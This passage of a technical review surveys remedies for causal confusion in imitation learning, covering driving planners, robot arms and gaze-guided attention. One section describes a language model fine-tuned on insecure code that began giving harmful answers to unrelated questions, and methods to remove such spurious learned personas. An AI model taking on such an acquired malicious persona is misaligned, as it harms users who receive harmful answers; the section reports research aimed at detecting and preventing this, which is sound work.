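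The comparison favors the new method in two ways. Seo and colleagues judged the remaining leakage by the same measure their method minimizes, and they chose the penalty's weight by the score in the environment, as they also did for the adversary. They found that the weight with the least leakage did not always score best, and they don't know how to choose the weight from recordings alone.

### Predicting the change in action

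The adversary has worked poorly on camera images. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement there was not significant. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, replaced it with a different network design, which has two parts:

1. A memory network sees the recent frames and learns to predict how much the action changes, $a_t - a_{t-1}$.
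2. A policy network sees only the current frame and an internal feature of the memory network, and learns to predict the action $a_t$.

A stop-gradient between the memory network and the policy prevents the policy's loss from changing the memory network. Without it, training could turn the memory feature back into a record of the previous action.

The traffic-light recording shows why the change in action is a better target. The previous action removes 92% of the uncertainty about the current action but only 9% of the uncertainty about the change. The change is zero in every frame except the one where the light has just turned green. To predict the change in that frame, the memory network needs information about what made the driver act differently.

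Chuang and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator and withheld the car's speed from every policy. In dense traffic, in the training town and weather, the design completed 52.0% of episodes, compared with 34.1% for plain cloning on the same seven frames and 13.1% for cloning on one frame. The adversarial method completed 31.2%, less than plain cloning on seven frames.

They also measured reliance on the previous action by replacing all the past frames with copies of the current one, so that a moving car appeared to be standing still. A policy that copies its previous action should then stop, even if the road ahead is clear. Among frames in which the policy would otherwise have kept driving, plain cloning stopped in 40.9% and the new design in 16.2%. The test does not isolate the effect of the previous action, because it also changes the car's apparent speed, which a policy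 may use for good reasons. But it suggests that the design reduced the reliance by more than half without eliminating it.

Other results make it less certain that the gain came from predicting the change. When the memory network learned to predict the previous action itself, which ought to encourage copying, the policy still completed 47.0% of episodes, closer to the full design than to plain cloning. The split into two networks with a block between them may therefore account for much of the gain. Giving both networks the full history, with ordinary cloning as the target, lowered success to 23.7%, so a larger network alone does not explain the gain.

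Chuang and colleagues also tried to remove earlier actions by having the memory network predict the change in action relative to several past frames. Success barely changed, at 52.0% with one target, 52.6% with two and 50.7% with four. Either the older actions were not a problem in this task or the extra targets did not remove them.

This method, too, did badly when other researchers tested it. In experiments by Seo and colleagues, it scored below plain cloning in all nine settings, including 25.3 against 52.5 in lane following. They attribute this to the lack of any explicit penalty on the previous action. Their version used small networks on joint positions, or on fixed image features in the driving task, so it may also have done badly because the design needs an image network trained along with it.

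### Long histories in newer robot policies

Many recent robot policies do not copy in the way Wen and colleagues described. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, this time on diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise. Older policies trained by regression were again more predictable from their last action than the experts were, but the diffusion policies were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the experts, so they made too little use of the past.

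Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which is the opposite of what the adversary does. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as delivering exactly two scoops, success averaged 70%. Policies without history averaged 15%, and policies with history but without the extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. Removing information about past actions from these policies would probably have made them worse.

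Predicting past actions does not always help either. Mark and colleagues tested it on four real-robot tasks of their own.

| Task | Current frame only | Plain history | History with past actions predicted | Selected key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swapping a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
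| Rebuilding a stacked puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Past actions show which puzzle pieces the robot has already placed, but they reveal little about the drawers, because the arm pulls back in the same way after finding a drawer empty and after failing to grasp the key. The method in the last column uses a vision-language model to pick out the few past frames in which something relevant happened, such as a drawer opening, and gives the policy only those.

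Mark and colleagues argue that the copycat problem is one of several ways in which a long history misleads a policy. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations cover few of them. An adversary aimed at the previous action would not fix this poor coverage, but more varied demonstrations might. In the mug task, adding data at first made the plain-history policy worse, but with enough data it matched the policy using key frames. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) also notes that a longer window does not guarantee better performance. Its policy instead keeps a compact estimate of an object's physical properties, such as an off-center weight that the robot detected while lifting the object.

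### Removing directions from a language model

Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is also a form of behavioral cloning, and the examples can contain nuisances. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, discuss a well-known case, in which a model trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same code presented as teaching material did not have this effect. They conclude that the model had picked up the malicious persona behind the examples as well as the coding task. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses such cases by removing a chosen concept while the model trains. Someone first identifies a direction $v$, of length one, that represents the concept in the model's internal activations $h$.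 Training then replaces the activations with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

so nothing along that direction can contribute to the answer. If $h$ is (3, 2) and $v$ is (1, 0), then $h'$ is (0, 2).

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. Somebody has to know and label the unwanted concept in advance, but the harmful answers in the insecure-code case were unexpected. The projection also removes everything along the direction, including information the task needs, which can lower performance. An adversary that is not given the current action can likewise remove information the task needs.

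Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model without protection and finds the strongest direction of change in each trained weight matrix. It then fine-tunes the original model again while blocking change along those directions, which leaves intact whatever the model had already stored there. When the training data was insecure code, this eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the gain on the coding task. When it was bad medical advice, harmful answers fell about fivefold. The method relies on the nuisance changing the weights more strongly and more uniformly than the task does. If the task has the stronger effect, the strongest direction may belong to the task, so the researchers suggest inspecting the directions before deciding whether to block them.

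## Withholding whole inputs in driving and robot control

Adversarial training leaves the nuisance in the input and trains the network not to use it. Designers can instead withhold an entire input from the policy, or hide it in some of the training examples. Withholding an input requires no second network, but it removes any useful information the input carried, such as a car's speed, and the policy may still infer the driver's last action from other inputs.

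### Past-motion dropout in ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving planner for Waymo on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of human driving. The planner receives top-down drawings of the road, traffic lights, other vehicles and route. One drawing shows the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of points.

A planner could learn a shortcut from the trail of past positions. When a human driver approaches a stop sign, the trail soon shows the car slowing down, so the planner could learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. When that planner drives, it never begins to slow, so it doesn't stop for the sign. Past-motion dropout removes the trail from half of the training examples and leaves only the current position, so in those examples the planner has to predict the stop from the sign.

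When the trail is erased, the planner has no record of how fast the car is going. In one example, its prediction of the next position spreads out along the direction of travel. The trail is always visible at deployment, so the planner has the speed information again. But the shortcut also returns, because the half of the training examples that keep the trail still reward extrapolating from it.

All five versions of the planner that Bansal and colleagues compared used the dropout, so how much it helped is unknown. Dropout alone was clearly not enough. The version with no other remedy hit a parked car in about half of 20 test scenarios and never recovered when started off-center on a curve. The final version, which also trained on artificially disturbed driving and on penalties for collisions, hit the parked car in 10% of scenarios. Yet the dropout-only version had lower open-loop error on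 ordinary recordings than the final version.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the final planner responded to the right causes. They ran 20 scenarios with and without stop signs, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the planner behaved correctly in all of them. They did not alter the trail of past motion in the same way, so the test doesn't show how much the planner still relied on it.

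### PlanTF: past motion, speed and steering

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, studied which facts about its own car a planner should receive. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. Its open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the recorded one. Its two closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations in which the planner drives. For one score, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements, and for the other, they react to the planner's car. All three scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

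| What the planner receives about its own car | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Current position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| The same, plus speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| The same, plus acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| The same, plus steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |
| All of these, with state dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

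The planner with past motion had the best open-loop score and by far the worst closed-loop scores. Withholding everything except position and heading raised the score in replayed traffic by 25 points, even though this left the planner without its own speed as an input.

That comparison depends on a second remedy. Cheng and colleagues also trained these planners on examples in which they shifted the car's current state at random and redrew the scene around its new position, so that the planner learned to return to the driver's path. Without those shifts, withholding speed and acceleration lowered the planner's score in replayed traffic from 80.7 to 71.9. The shifts added 14 points to the score of the planner with only position and heading, but just one point when the planner also had speed and acceleration. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the planner with the extra inputs was still extrapolating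 from its current motion.

To check for such a shortcut, they took a left-turn scene and changed only the steering reading, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians. The planned path swung off the road. The planner no longer received its past motion, but it relied on a current reading that reflects the driver's recent actions. They report this test only for planners without past motion, so it can't show whether withholding the past increased the reliance on steering or merely exposed it.

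Their remedy, the state dropout encoder, hides current readings at random during training:

1. Turn each reading into its own vector.
2. Drop the vectors for speed, acceleration and steering with a probability of 0.75 each, but always keep position and heading.
3. Combine the remaining vectors with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each one.
4. Keep every vector when the planner drives.

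If each reading is dropped independently, all three are missing from 42% of examples and all three are present in fewer than 2%. The planner is therefore trained with the full set much less often than ChauffeurNet is trained with its trail. The high rate seems to help. When Cheng and colleagues compared rates, the score in replayed traffic rose from 77.3 without dropout to 81.7 at a rate of 0.25 and 86.5 at 0.75, although their main results give 83.3 for the planner without dropout.

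With dropout, the planned path in the left turn changed less when the readings changed, so the planner relied on them less in that scene. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether it relied more on anything else. Compared with withholding the three readings completely, dropout improved the closed-loop scores by only about one point. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since two reported results for the same planner without dropout differ by 2.7 points in reactive traffic. On a harder set of scenarios, dropout did better than withholding in replayed traffic (72.7 against 68.4) but slightly worse in reactive traffic (61.7 against 63.1). Dropout's clearest advantage is a better open-loop score.

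The motion of other vehicles is a plausible substitute for the withheld readings, because the planner still received up to two seconds of it and a car in traffic usually moves at about the speed of its neighbors. *CarPLAN* (2026) describes a later planner, PLUTO, that trains on altered scenes, including some with the leading vehicle removed or the traffic light inverted, to discourage causal confusion.

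Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (*PlanT 2.0*, 2025) looked for shortcuts by altering the inputs of a planner that receives a list of objects. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign, the planner didn't react. These failures did not show in its score on a standard driving benchmark, which was the best among learned planners.

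### How open-loop scores reward the shortcut

Planners that ignore most of the scene can score well on recorded drives. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that AD-MLP, a simple network with no camera or other perception, achieved competitive open-loop scores on the nuScenes benchmark using the car's status and past path. A second network, Ego-MLP, did so without the past path.

Two planners can even swap rank between open-loop scoring and driving in replayed traffic. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, PDM-Open, which follows the center of a lane and largely ignores other vehicles, scored 84.1 open-loop and 52.8 in replayed traffic. PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules, scored 46.3 open-loop and 90.1 in replayed traffic. A remedy for causal confusion can thus work even if it lowers the open-loop score, though a low score does not prove that a planner drives well.

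Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent this. NAVSIM, for example, removes scenes that a constant-speed forecast nearly solves, and scores planners with a short simulation instead of their distance from the recorded path. *Driving on Memory* reports that a network given only the car's status is no longer competitive on NAVSIM with planners that use sensors.

### When the same readings help

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that speed and steering readings help or hurt a planner depending on how it is trained. They cite Diffusion Planner, which was trained on recordings and whose closed-loop performance fell by nearly 10 percentage points when it received extra readings of this kind. In their own comparison, the readings also hurt planners trained on recordings but helped DriveMLP, a small network that learns by driving in a simulator.

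DriveMLP earns a reward at each step for staying close to the human driver's recorded position and speed. The other vehicles replay the recording, and the episode ends if the car crashes, leaves the road or strays too far. Because the speed reading now results from the planner's own actions, maintaining speed earns little reward when the human braked. The planner can then use its speed for legitimate purposes, such as judging when to start braking.

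This reverses the advice to withhold speed, but only for designers who have a simulator and can run trials. Canevaro and colleagues see the result as evidence that their planner learned more correctly how the car's motion relates to the right action. A test like the one with the steering angle would show this more directly. They also suspect that cloned planners rely on how the other vehicles moved in the recordings, which would fail when those vehicles react to the car.

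### A drone that switched from one reading to another

Lee's drone experiment is the most direct test here of whether a policy shifts its reliance from one input to another, because Lee measured reliance after each change of inputs. After the cloned policy had switched from copying its last command to copying its measured velocity, Lee collected more data with DAgger and retrained the policy in several ways. The table shows how much the commanded velocity changed, in meters per second, in the same input-swapping test.

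| Training | Last command swapped | Velocity swapped | Image swapped | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DAgger rounds, all inputs | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 12.8% |
| Three rounds, last command withheld | – | 1.10 | – | 11.1% |
| Three rounds, both readings withheld | 0.33 | – | 0.43 | 13.3% |
| Three rounds, both readings hidden in half of frames | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 15.6% |

Only withholding both readings made the policy use its camera much. It also raised the error on the expert's frames to 0.31 meters per second, from 0.04 with dropout, probably because a single image doesn't show how fast the drone is flying. The last command still had some influence, because Lee had removed it only from the networks that choose the action. A separate network that forecasts the next observation still received it and passed some of that information on.

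Most of the copying remained with dropout in half of the frames, because training still rewarded copying in the other half. None of these recipes beat the policy from the first DAgger round, which completed 21.1% of missions, and the differences among the four in the table could be due to chance. Lee trained each policy only once.

### Robot arms without joint or hand-position readings

Most robot arms report their joint angles or the position of the hand, and most cloned policies receive these readings along with camera images. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without these readings in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*. In their main example, a robot puts a pen in a holder. They recorded 300 demonstrations with the tabletop at 80 cm and tested the policy at other heights. The results table gives successes out of 30.

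| Hand-position reading | Wrist cameras | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | One normal | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Given, adjusted for the table's height | One normal | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Given, with random errors of up to 5 cm in training | One normal | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Withheld | One normal | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Withheld | Two wide-angle | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the best evidence that the policy relied on the height reading. Zhao, Lu and colleagues changed only that reading, giving the policy the value it would have received at 80 cm, and the policy's success rose from 0 to 30 at both new heights. When the table height is fixed, the hand's height predicts when to grasp, although the right moment actually depends on where the pen is.

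The remedy has two conditions. First, the policy must command movements of the hand relative to its current position. If it commands changes in joint angles, the same change moves the hand differently depending on the arm's posture, which the policy no longer knows. With joint-angle or absolute commands, policies without the reading succeeded every time at the original position but never at a new height or location.

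The other condition is that the cameras show everything the task requires. Withholding the readings raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights on three pick-and-place tasks. At new horizontal positions, it raised average success from 6% to 64% across those three tasks, folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. On tests that matched the demonstrations, policies with and without the readings did about equally well, including on the simulated LIBERO tasks (93.8% with and 94.5% without).

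Removing the overhead camera also helped. When the holder had moved by 5 or 10 cm, the pen policy succeeded in 58% of trials with two wide-angle wrist cameras and an overhead camera, and in all of them with the wrist cameras alone. Removing the overhead camera also raised success from 0% to 100% with the table at 100 cm, and from 0% to 80% with the holder moved by 20 cm. The wrist cameras travel with the hand, so the pen looks much the same in their images wherever it is, while the overhead image changes with the layout.

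The overhead camera may therefore have partly replaced the position reading. But policies with the reading had already failed almost completely in new positions, so any reliance they had on the overhead view would have gone unnoticed. Zhao, Lu and colleagues did not swap the images to compare that reliance with and without the reading. They warn that policies without the readings can be sensitive to the background, and may need more training if the robot and table move to another part of the room.

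### Later results on robot arms

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, also found that adding proprioceptive readings hurt. Policies with the readings did 15.8% worse than camera-only policies. To find out when the readings hurt, they had a camera-only policy perform an assembly task and handed control to a policy with both inputs for ten steps at a time. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it caused failures when the arm had to change its motion and locate a part. For those moments, they propose weakening the training signal to the part of the network that processes the readings, which keeps the readings available for steady movement.

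Withholding can also remove information a robot needs. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot whose gripper was closed before it reached a cup, so that the proprioceptive readings suggested a successful grasp while the camera showed an empty hand. The robot carried on toward the goal in 46 of 50 trials. With the readings set to zero, it did so in only 17 and went back for the cup in the other 33. But zeroing the readings also lowered success from 70% to 40% in ordinary trials and from 94.2% to 90.5% on LIBERO. The real robot used joint-angle commands, which may explain part of its drop in success.

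*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of policies trained with and without the readings on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Success was 54.6% without the readings and between 55.7% and 57.7% with them, depending on where the readings entered the network. Only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. On longer tasks with two or three stages, a policy without the readings succeeded in 28.4% of trials, and one that received the last eight readings succeeded in 39.0%. Giving the policy the current reading repeated eight times raised success to only 30.8%, so the policy benefited from information about recent movement. Much longer histories made performance worse, especially in tasks with knobs and switches. The tests used new episodes of familiar tasks, where a shortcut based on position is more likely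 to keep working than at a new table height.

Withholding the robot's position readings can also hurt performance when the camera moves instead of the table. *Adapt3R* (2025) tested policies that turn camera images into a three-dimensional map centered on the robot's hand. Under the original conditions, they did slightly better without the readings. After a large change in camera position, one of them succeeded in 45% of trials without the readings and 76% with them, and two other designs showed the same pattern. The position readings stayed reliable after the camera moved, but the images did not, so withholding the readings removed the more reliable input.

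## Training a policy's attention to follow human gaze

Withholding an input works only if the misleading information arrives as a separate input. A dashboard light in a camera image is part of the image, so it can't be withheld this way, and designers often don't know in advance which part of an image will mislead the policy. Human gaze hints at which parts matter, because people tend to look at the things they are about to act on, and an eye tracker can record where they look while they demonstrate the task.

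Banayeeanzade and colleagues retested OREO on human play while developing a gaze method called GABRIL. GABRIL trains the policy's image network to be active where the expert looked and inactive elsewhere. It uses gaze only during training, so the deployed policy needs no eye tracker.

### From gaze points to a mask

An eye tracker gives one point on the screen for each frame. A single point is a poor record of what a player is using, because the player may remember an enemy glimpsed a moment ago or may already be planning around an object before looking at it. GABRIL therefore adds up blurred points from the frames before and after frame $i$:

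$$\bar{g}_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal{N}\left([x_{i+j},\, y_{i+j}],\; \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\right)$$

Each $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell-shaped spot centered on the gaze point $j$ frames away, and γ sets its width. Because α and β are below 1, spots from more distant frames have less weight and are wider. The mask $g_i$ is the sum of these spots, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is therefore high where the gaze stayed on one object for several frames and low where the eyes only passed quickly.

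For Atari, the settings were α = 0.7, β = 0.99 and γ = 15. With these values, a gaze point five frames away has 17% of the current point's weight, and its spot is only 5% wider. If γ is in pixels of the 84 × 84 screen, a single spot stays above half its peak height over about 14% of the screen, so the mask can pick out a region but can't separate a ball from something next to it.

### Pulling the activation map toward the mask

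GABRIL computes the policy's attention map from the last convolutional layer:

1. Run the image through the convolutional layers, which output a grid of cells with many numbers (channels) in each.
2. Take the absolute value of every number and average over the channels, so that each cell has one value.
3. Apply a softmax, which makes all the values positive and makes them sum to 1.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

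If $\psi(o)$ is the layer's output for image $o$ and $\phi$ stands for steps 2 to 4, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The second is the squared difference between the map and the mask, averaged over $N$ frames and $M$ pixels. The weight λ was 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for driving.

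With these formulas, the map usually can't match the mask exactly, because the map's values must sum to 1. Suppose the mask is 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 in four cells. The closest map is 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. The loss therefore favors a map that is more concentrated than the gaze, and an object the player only remembers may get no attention.

### Masked images, extra channels and guided dropout

Earlier methods used gaze in other ways, and several of them still let the policy use the nuisance. *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict where a player would look, then multiplied the game image by the predicted heatmap to darken everything else. One pathway of the policy receives the darkened image and another receives the original, because players also act on things they remember. Scores rose in all eight games tested, for example from 252 to 789 in Seaquest. But a number printed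 on the screen would still be fully visible in the second pathway.

*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) added the heatmap to the image as an extra channel. The heatmaps came from people clicking on the relevant parts of a few images and from a network trained on those clicks. On four simulated robot tasks learned from rewards, average success was 46% with the plain image, 58% with the extra channel and 36% with a masked image. The extra channel marks the relevant regions, but a cloning loss does not discourage the policy from using other regions.

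*Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (Chen, Liu et al., 2019) introduced gaze-modulated dropout (GMD), which drops image features more often the further they are from the gaze. In the chosen setting, the drop probability was zero at the center of gaze and 70% where the gaze map was empty. At deployment, GMD multiplies each feature by its probability of being kept, so a nuisance feature far from the gaze still gets through at 30% strength. In a driving simulator, GMD cut steering error on unfamiliar tracks by 23.5% compared with ordinary dropout. It also beat a version that always favored the center of the image, so the gain did not come only from drivers mostly looking straight ahead.

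AGIL, ViSaRL and GMD all need a heatmap at deployment, which a second network has to predict. Coverage-based gaze loss (CGL), from *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* by Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), needs gaze only in training and is GABRIL's closest predecessor. It penalizes a map $f$ for missing places where the player looked:

$$\sum_{\text{cells}} g \log \frac{g}{f}$$

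Saran and colleagues did not want to penalize activity where the player wasn't looking, because people can attend to something without looking at it. However, $f$ also sums to 1, so activity elsewhere does raise the loss. If the player looks at one cell and $f$ is split evenly between that cell and another, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, instead of 0. GABRIL penalizes such activity deliberately.

### Scores on 15 Atari games

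Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared these methods on their recordings of human play. They also tested GRIL, from *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021), which predicts the gaze point as a second output. Another added method was contrastive and trains on copies of each image with either the looked-at regions or the rest blurred. The table gives each method's gain over plain cloning, as a percentage of plain cloning's score in the same game.

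| Method | Use of gaze | Mean gain, confounded | Median gain, confounded | Mean gain, original games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra input channel | −1.4% | −0.3% | −11.8% |
| Contrastive | Blurred copies | 0.6% | −0.3% | 1.3% |
| CGL | Loss on the map | 0.8% | −1.3% | 1.4% |
| AGIL | Masked image | 8.0% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| GRIL | Second output | 12.8% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GMD | Guided dropout | 17.9% | 15.8% | 9.6% |
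| GABRIL | Loss on the map | 27.1% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| GABRIL and OREO | Loss on the map | 29.3% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| GABRIL and GMD | Loss on the map, guided dropout | 32.7% | 27.0% | 22.7% |

GABRIL scored higher than plain cloning in 13 of the 15 confounded games and within 0.2% of it in the other two, RoadRunner and UpNDown. DemonAttack contributed the most to the mean gain, which is still about 24% without it. GMD beat GABRIL in six games, including RoadRunner (15,600 against 9,166), but scored well below plain cloning in Phoenix and DemonAttack.

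OREO alone gained 11.3% on the confounded games, so adding OREO to GABRIL helped much less than adding GABRIL to OREO. On the original games, each method gained 13.0% alone and the two together gained 21.9%, which suggests that they help in partly different ways there.

GABRIL's gain roughly doubled when the previous action appeared on the screen, as expected if the gaze loss reduced the policy's reliance on that number. The gains of GMD and GRIL also grew, but OREO's did not. This evidence is indirect because none of these scores comes from changing the printed number and observing how the policy responds.

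CGL had performed better in its inventors' own confounded test on 20 games, where scores fell by 34.0% with CGL and by 47.8% with plain cloning. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used new recordings because plain cloning had done badly on the earlier dataset, and a weak baseline leaves more room for any remedy to help.

They say that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem, even though the printed number is the previous action. Gaze can help a policy ignore that number because it sits in one place that players have no reason to watch. When a policy instead infers the previous action from how objects moved between frames, the clues are on the same objects that the player is watching, so gaze can't separate the nuisance from the cause.

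### Driving, and training with a fifth of the gaze data

For the CARLA simulator, Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose the 10 of 44 driving tasks that seemed most likely to produce causal confusion and recorded 20 drives on each, 71 minutes in total. GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on 40 routes like those in the recordings and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. No other method they tested did better. The contrastive method, which had almost no effect on Atari, came second. They trained only one model per method, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

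Because gaze data is expensive to collect, the GABRIL paper also tests training on all the demonstrations while applying the gaze loss to only some of them. It reports that GABRIL still performed reasonably well with 20% of the gaze data. The experiment covered only DemonAttack and Seaquest, the two original games where GABRIL had gained the most. The paper's plots also show the spread between runs at a fifth of its true size, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

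### What the robustness proposition requires

Banayeeanzade and colleagues support the method with a proposition. They call a policy robust if its actions stay the same when somebody changes the nuisances and leaves the causes alone. The proposition says that a policy is robust under two conditions. The first is that the expert's gaze $g$ ignores nuisances:

$$P(g \mid \text{do}(s,t)) = P(g \mid \text{do}(s,t'))$$

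Here $s$ stands for the causes, $t$ and $t'$ for two settings of the nuisances, and "do" for an intervention. The other condition is that the map $\phi$ reproduces the gaze exactly and is invertible, which means that the network's whole representation can be worked out from the gaze map. If so, the action is a function of gaze alone:

$$\pi(o) = f(\psi(o)) = f(\phi^{-1}(g))$$

Changing a nuisance does not change the gaze, so it can't change the action either.

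The condition on gaze probably holds for the printed number, but only because the players most likely never saw it. The paper describes one set of recordings and says that the number was added to the training images. A real brake light is a harder case because drivers do glance at their dashboards, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that nuisances can distract even an expert.

The condition on the map would make the policy useless for many tasks. For example, a driver waiting at a junction looks at the traffic light whether it is red or green. If the gaze is the same in both cases, a policy that depends on gaze alone must take the same action in both, because gaze shows where the light is but not what color it is.

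GABRIL's map is not invertible, since a cell whose two channels hold 3 and 1 has the same average absolute value as one with 1 and 3, or −2 and 2. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept this because a useful image network has to encode more than the gaze. They also point out that a policy that always gives the same action would count as robust. The proposition motivates their loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained policy ignores nuisances, because the representation can encode them as well as the gaze.

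### Gaze in larger robot policies

Two papers from 2026 train vision-language-action models with a similar loss, which applies the CGL formula to the attention from the written instruction to each patch of the camera image. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) uses a network that predicts human gaze, because its robot recordings had no eye-tracking data. Average success on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 82.0% to 90.8%, but fell to 41.6% when the gaze loss was weighted 10,000 times more heavily.

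In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 20 people as they controlled a robot while looking through its cameras. They tested the loss on 18 real tasks, with 100 trials per task and method, and average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. They also replaced the gaze with other targets on six of the tasks.

| Target for the attention | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
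| None | 59.5% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 49.5% |
| Center of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by a network | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

This is good evidence that the content of the gaze matters, since two attention targets without gaze information made the policy worse. But the benefit is sensitive to the loss's weight. Making the weight ten times larger lowered the average from 73.5% to 58.0%, slightly below the average without gaze.

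Half of the trials on the 18 tasks changed the scene by moving objects, changing how nearby ones looked or adding new distractors. Success rose by 10.0 points in these trials and by 11.0 in the standard ones. If the loss worked mainly by stopping the policy from relying on its surroundings, we would expect a clearly larger gain in the changed scenes. Better aim at small targets such as buttons and handles would explain the similar gains more simply. Pani and colleagues did not deliberately introduce a nuisance, so we can't tell from their trials which explanation is right.

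### How a correct-looking map can hide a shortcut

A cell in the last convolutional layer can contain information from distant parts of the image, as in OREO's encoder, so a map of where the network is active doesn't show where that information came from.

Suppose a cell over the ball in Pong has three channels. Two describe the ball and have values of 2. The third is +0.1 if the previous action was "up" and −0.1 if it was "down". Earlier layers computed this value from the printed number and passed it along. The average activity is 1.37 over the ball and zero over the number, so the map looks perfect. But if the next layer multiplies the third channel by 100, it adds 10 or −10 to the decision, and the number can outweigh the ball.

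GABRIL's loss may encourage this. A policy that moves the number's information into the cells over the ball avoids the gaze penalty and can still use the number to lower its cloning loss. Banayeeanzade and colleagues don't report how much any policy relied on the printed number, so whether trained policies do this is unknown. Their evidence that GABRIL attends to the right things is two activation maps from one drive. The activity in these maps covers a bicycle and the oncoming cars, but the maps come from the layer that the loss trains to match human gaze.

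Saran and colleagues recognized the same weakness in their activation maps, which could show only that the layer they had trained behaved as intended. So they blurred small patches of the screen one at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. In Breakout, the network trained with CGL now responded to the ball, but in MsPacman it did not respond to one of the two places where the player was looking.

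In the first of the two large robot policies that Pani and Yang trained, the loss shapes the attention from the instruction to the image, but the part of the network that produces actions has its own attention to the image. A nuisance could also influence the action through this second attention without appearing in the map.

### Saliency maps compared with masks and interventions

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, estimates how much each part of an input affects a network's output. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested whether networks with better-looking maps also generalize better. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart or pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital dataset (for the heart task) or were X-rayed from one view (for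 pneumonia). The test data reversed this pattern.

They compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask of the relevant region:

- Masked images scramble the pixels outside the region during training.
- ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal responses to the full image and the scrambled one.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those responses apart, and trains the first to prevent it.
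- GradMask and RRR penalize the output's sensitivity to pixels outside the region, so they train the saliency map directly, much as GABRIL trains its activation map.

The table gives averages over 10 training runs. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the most salient pixels match the mask.

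| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

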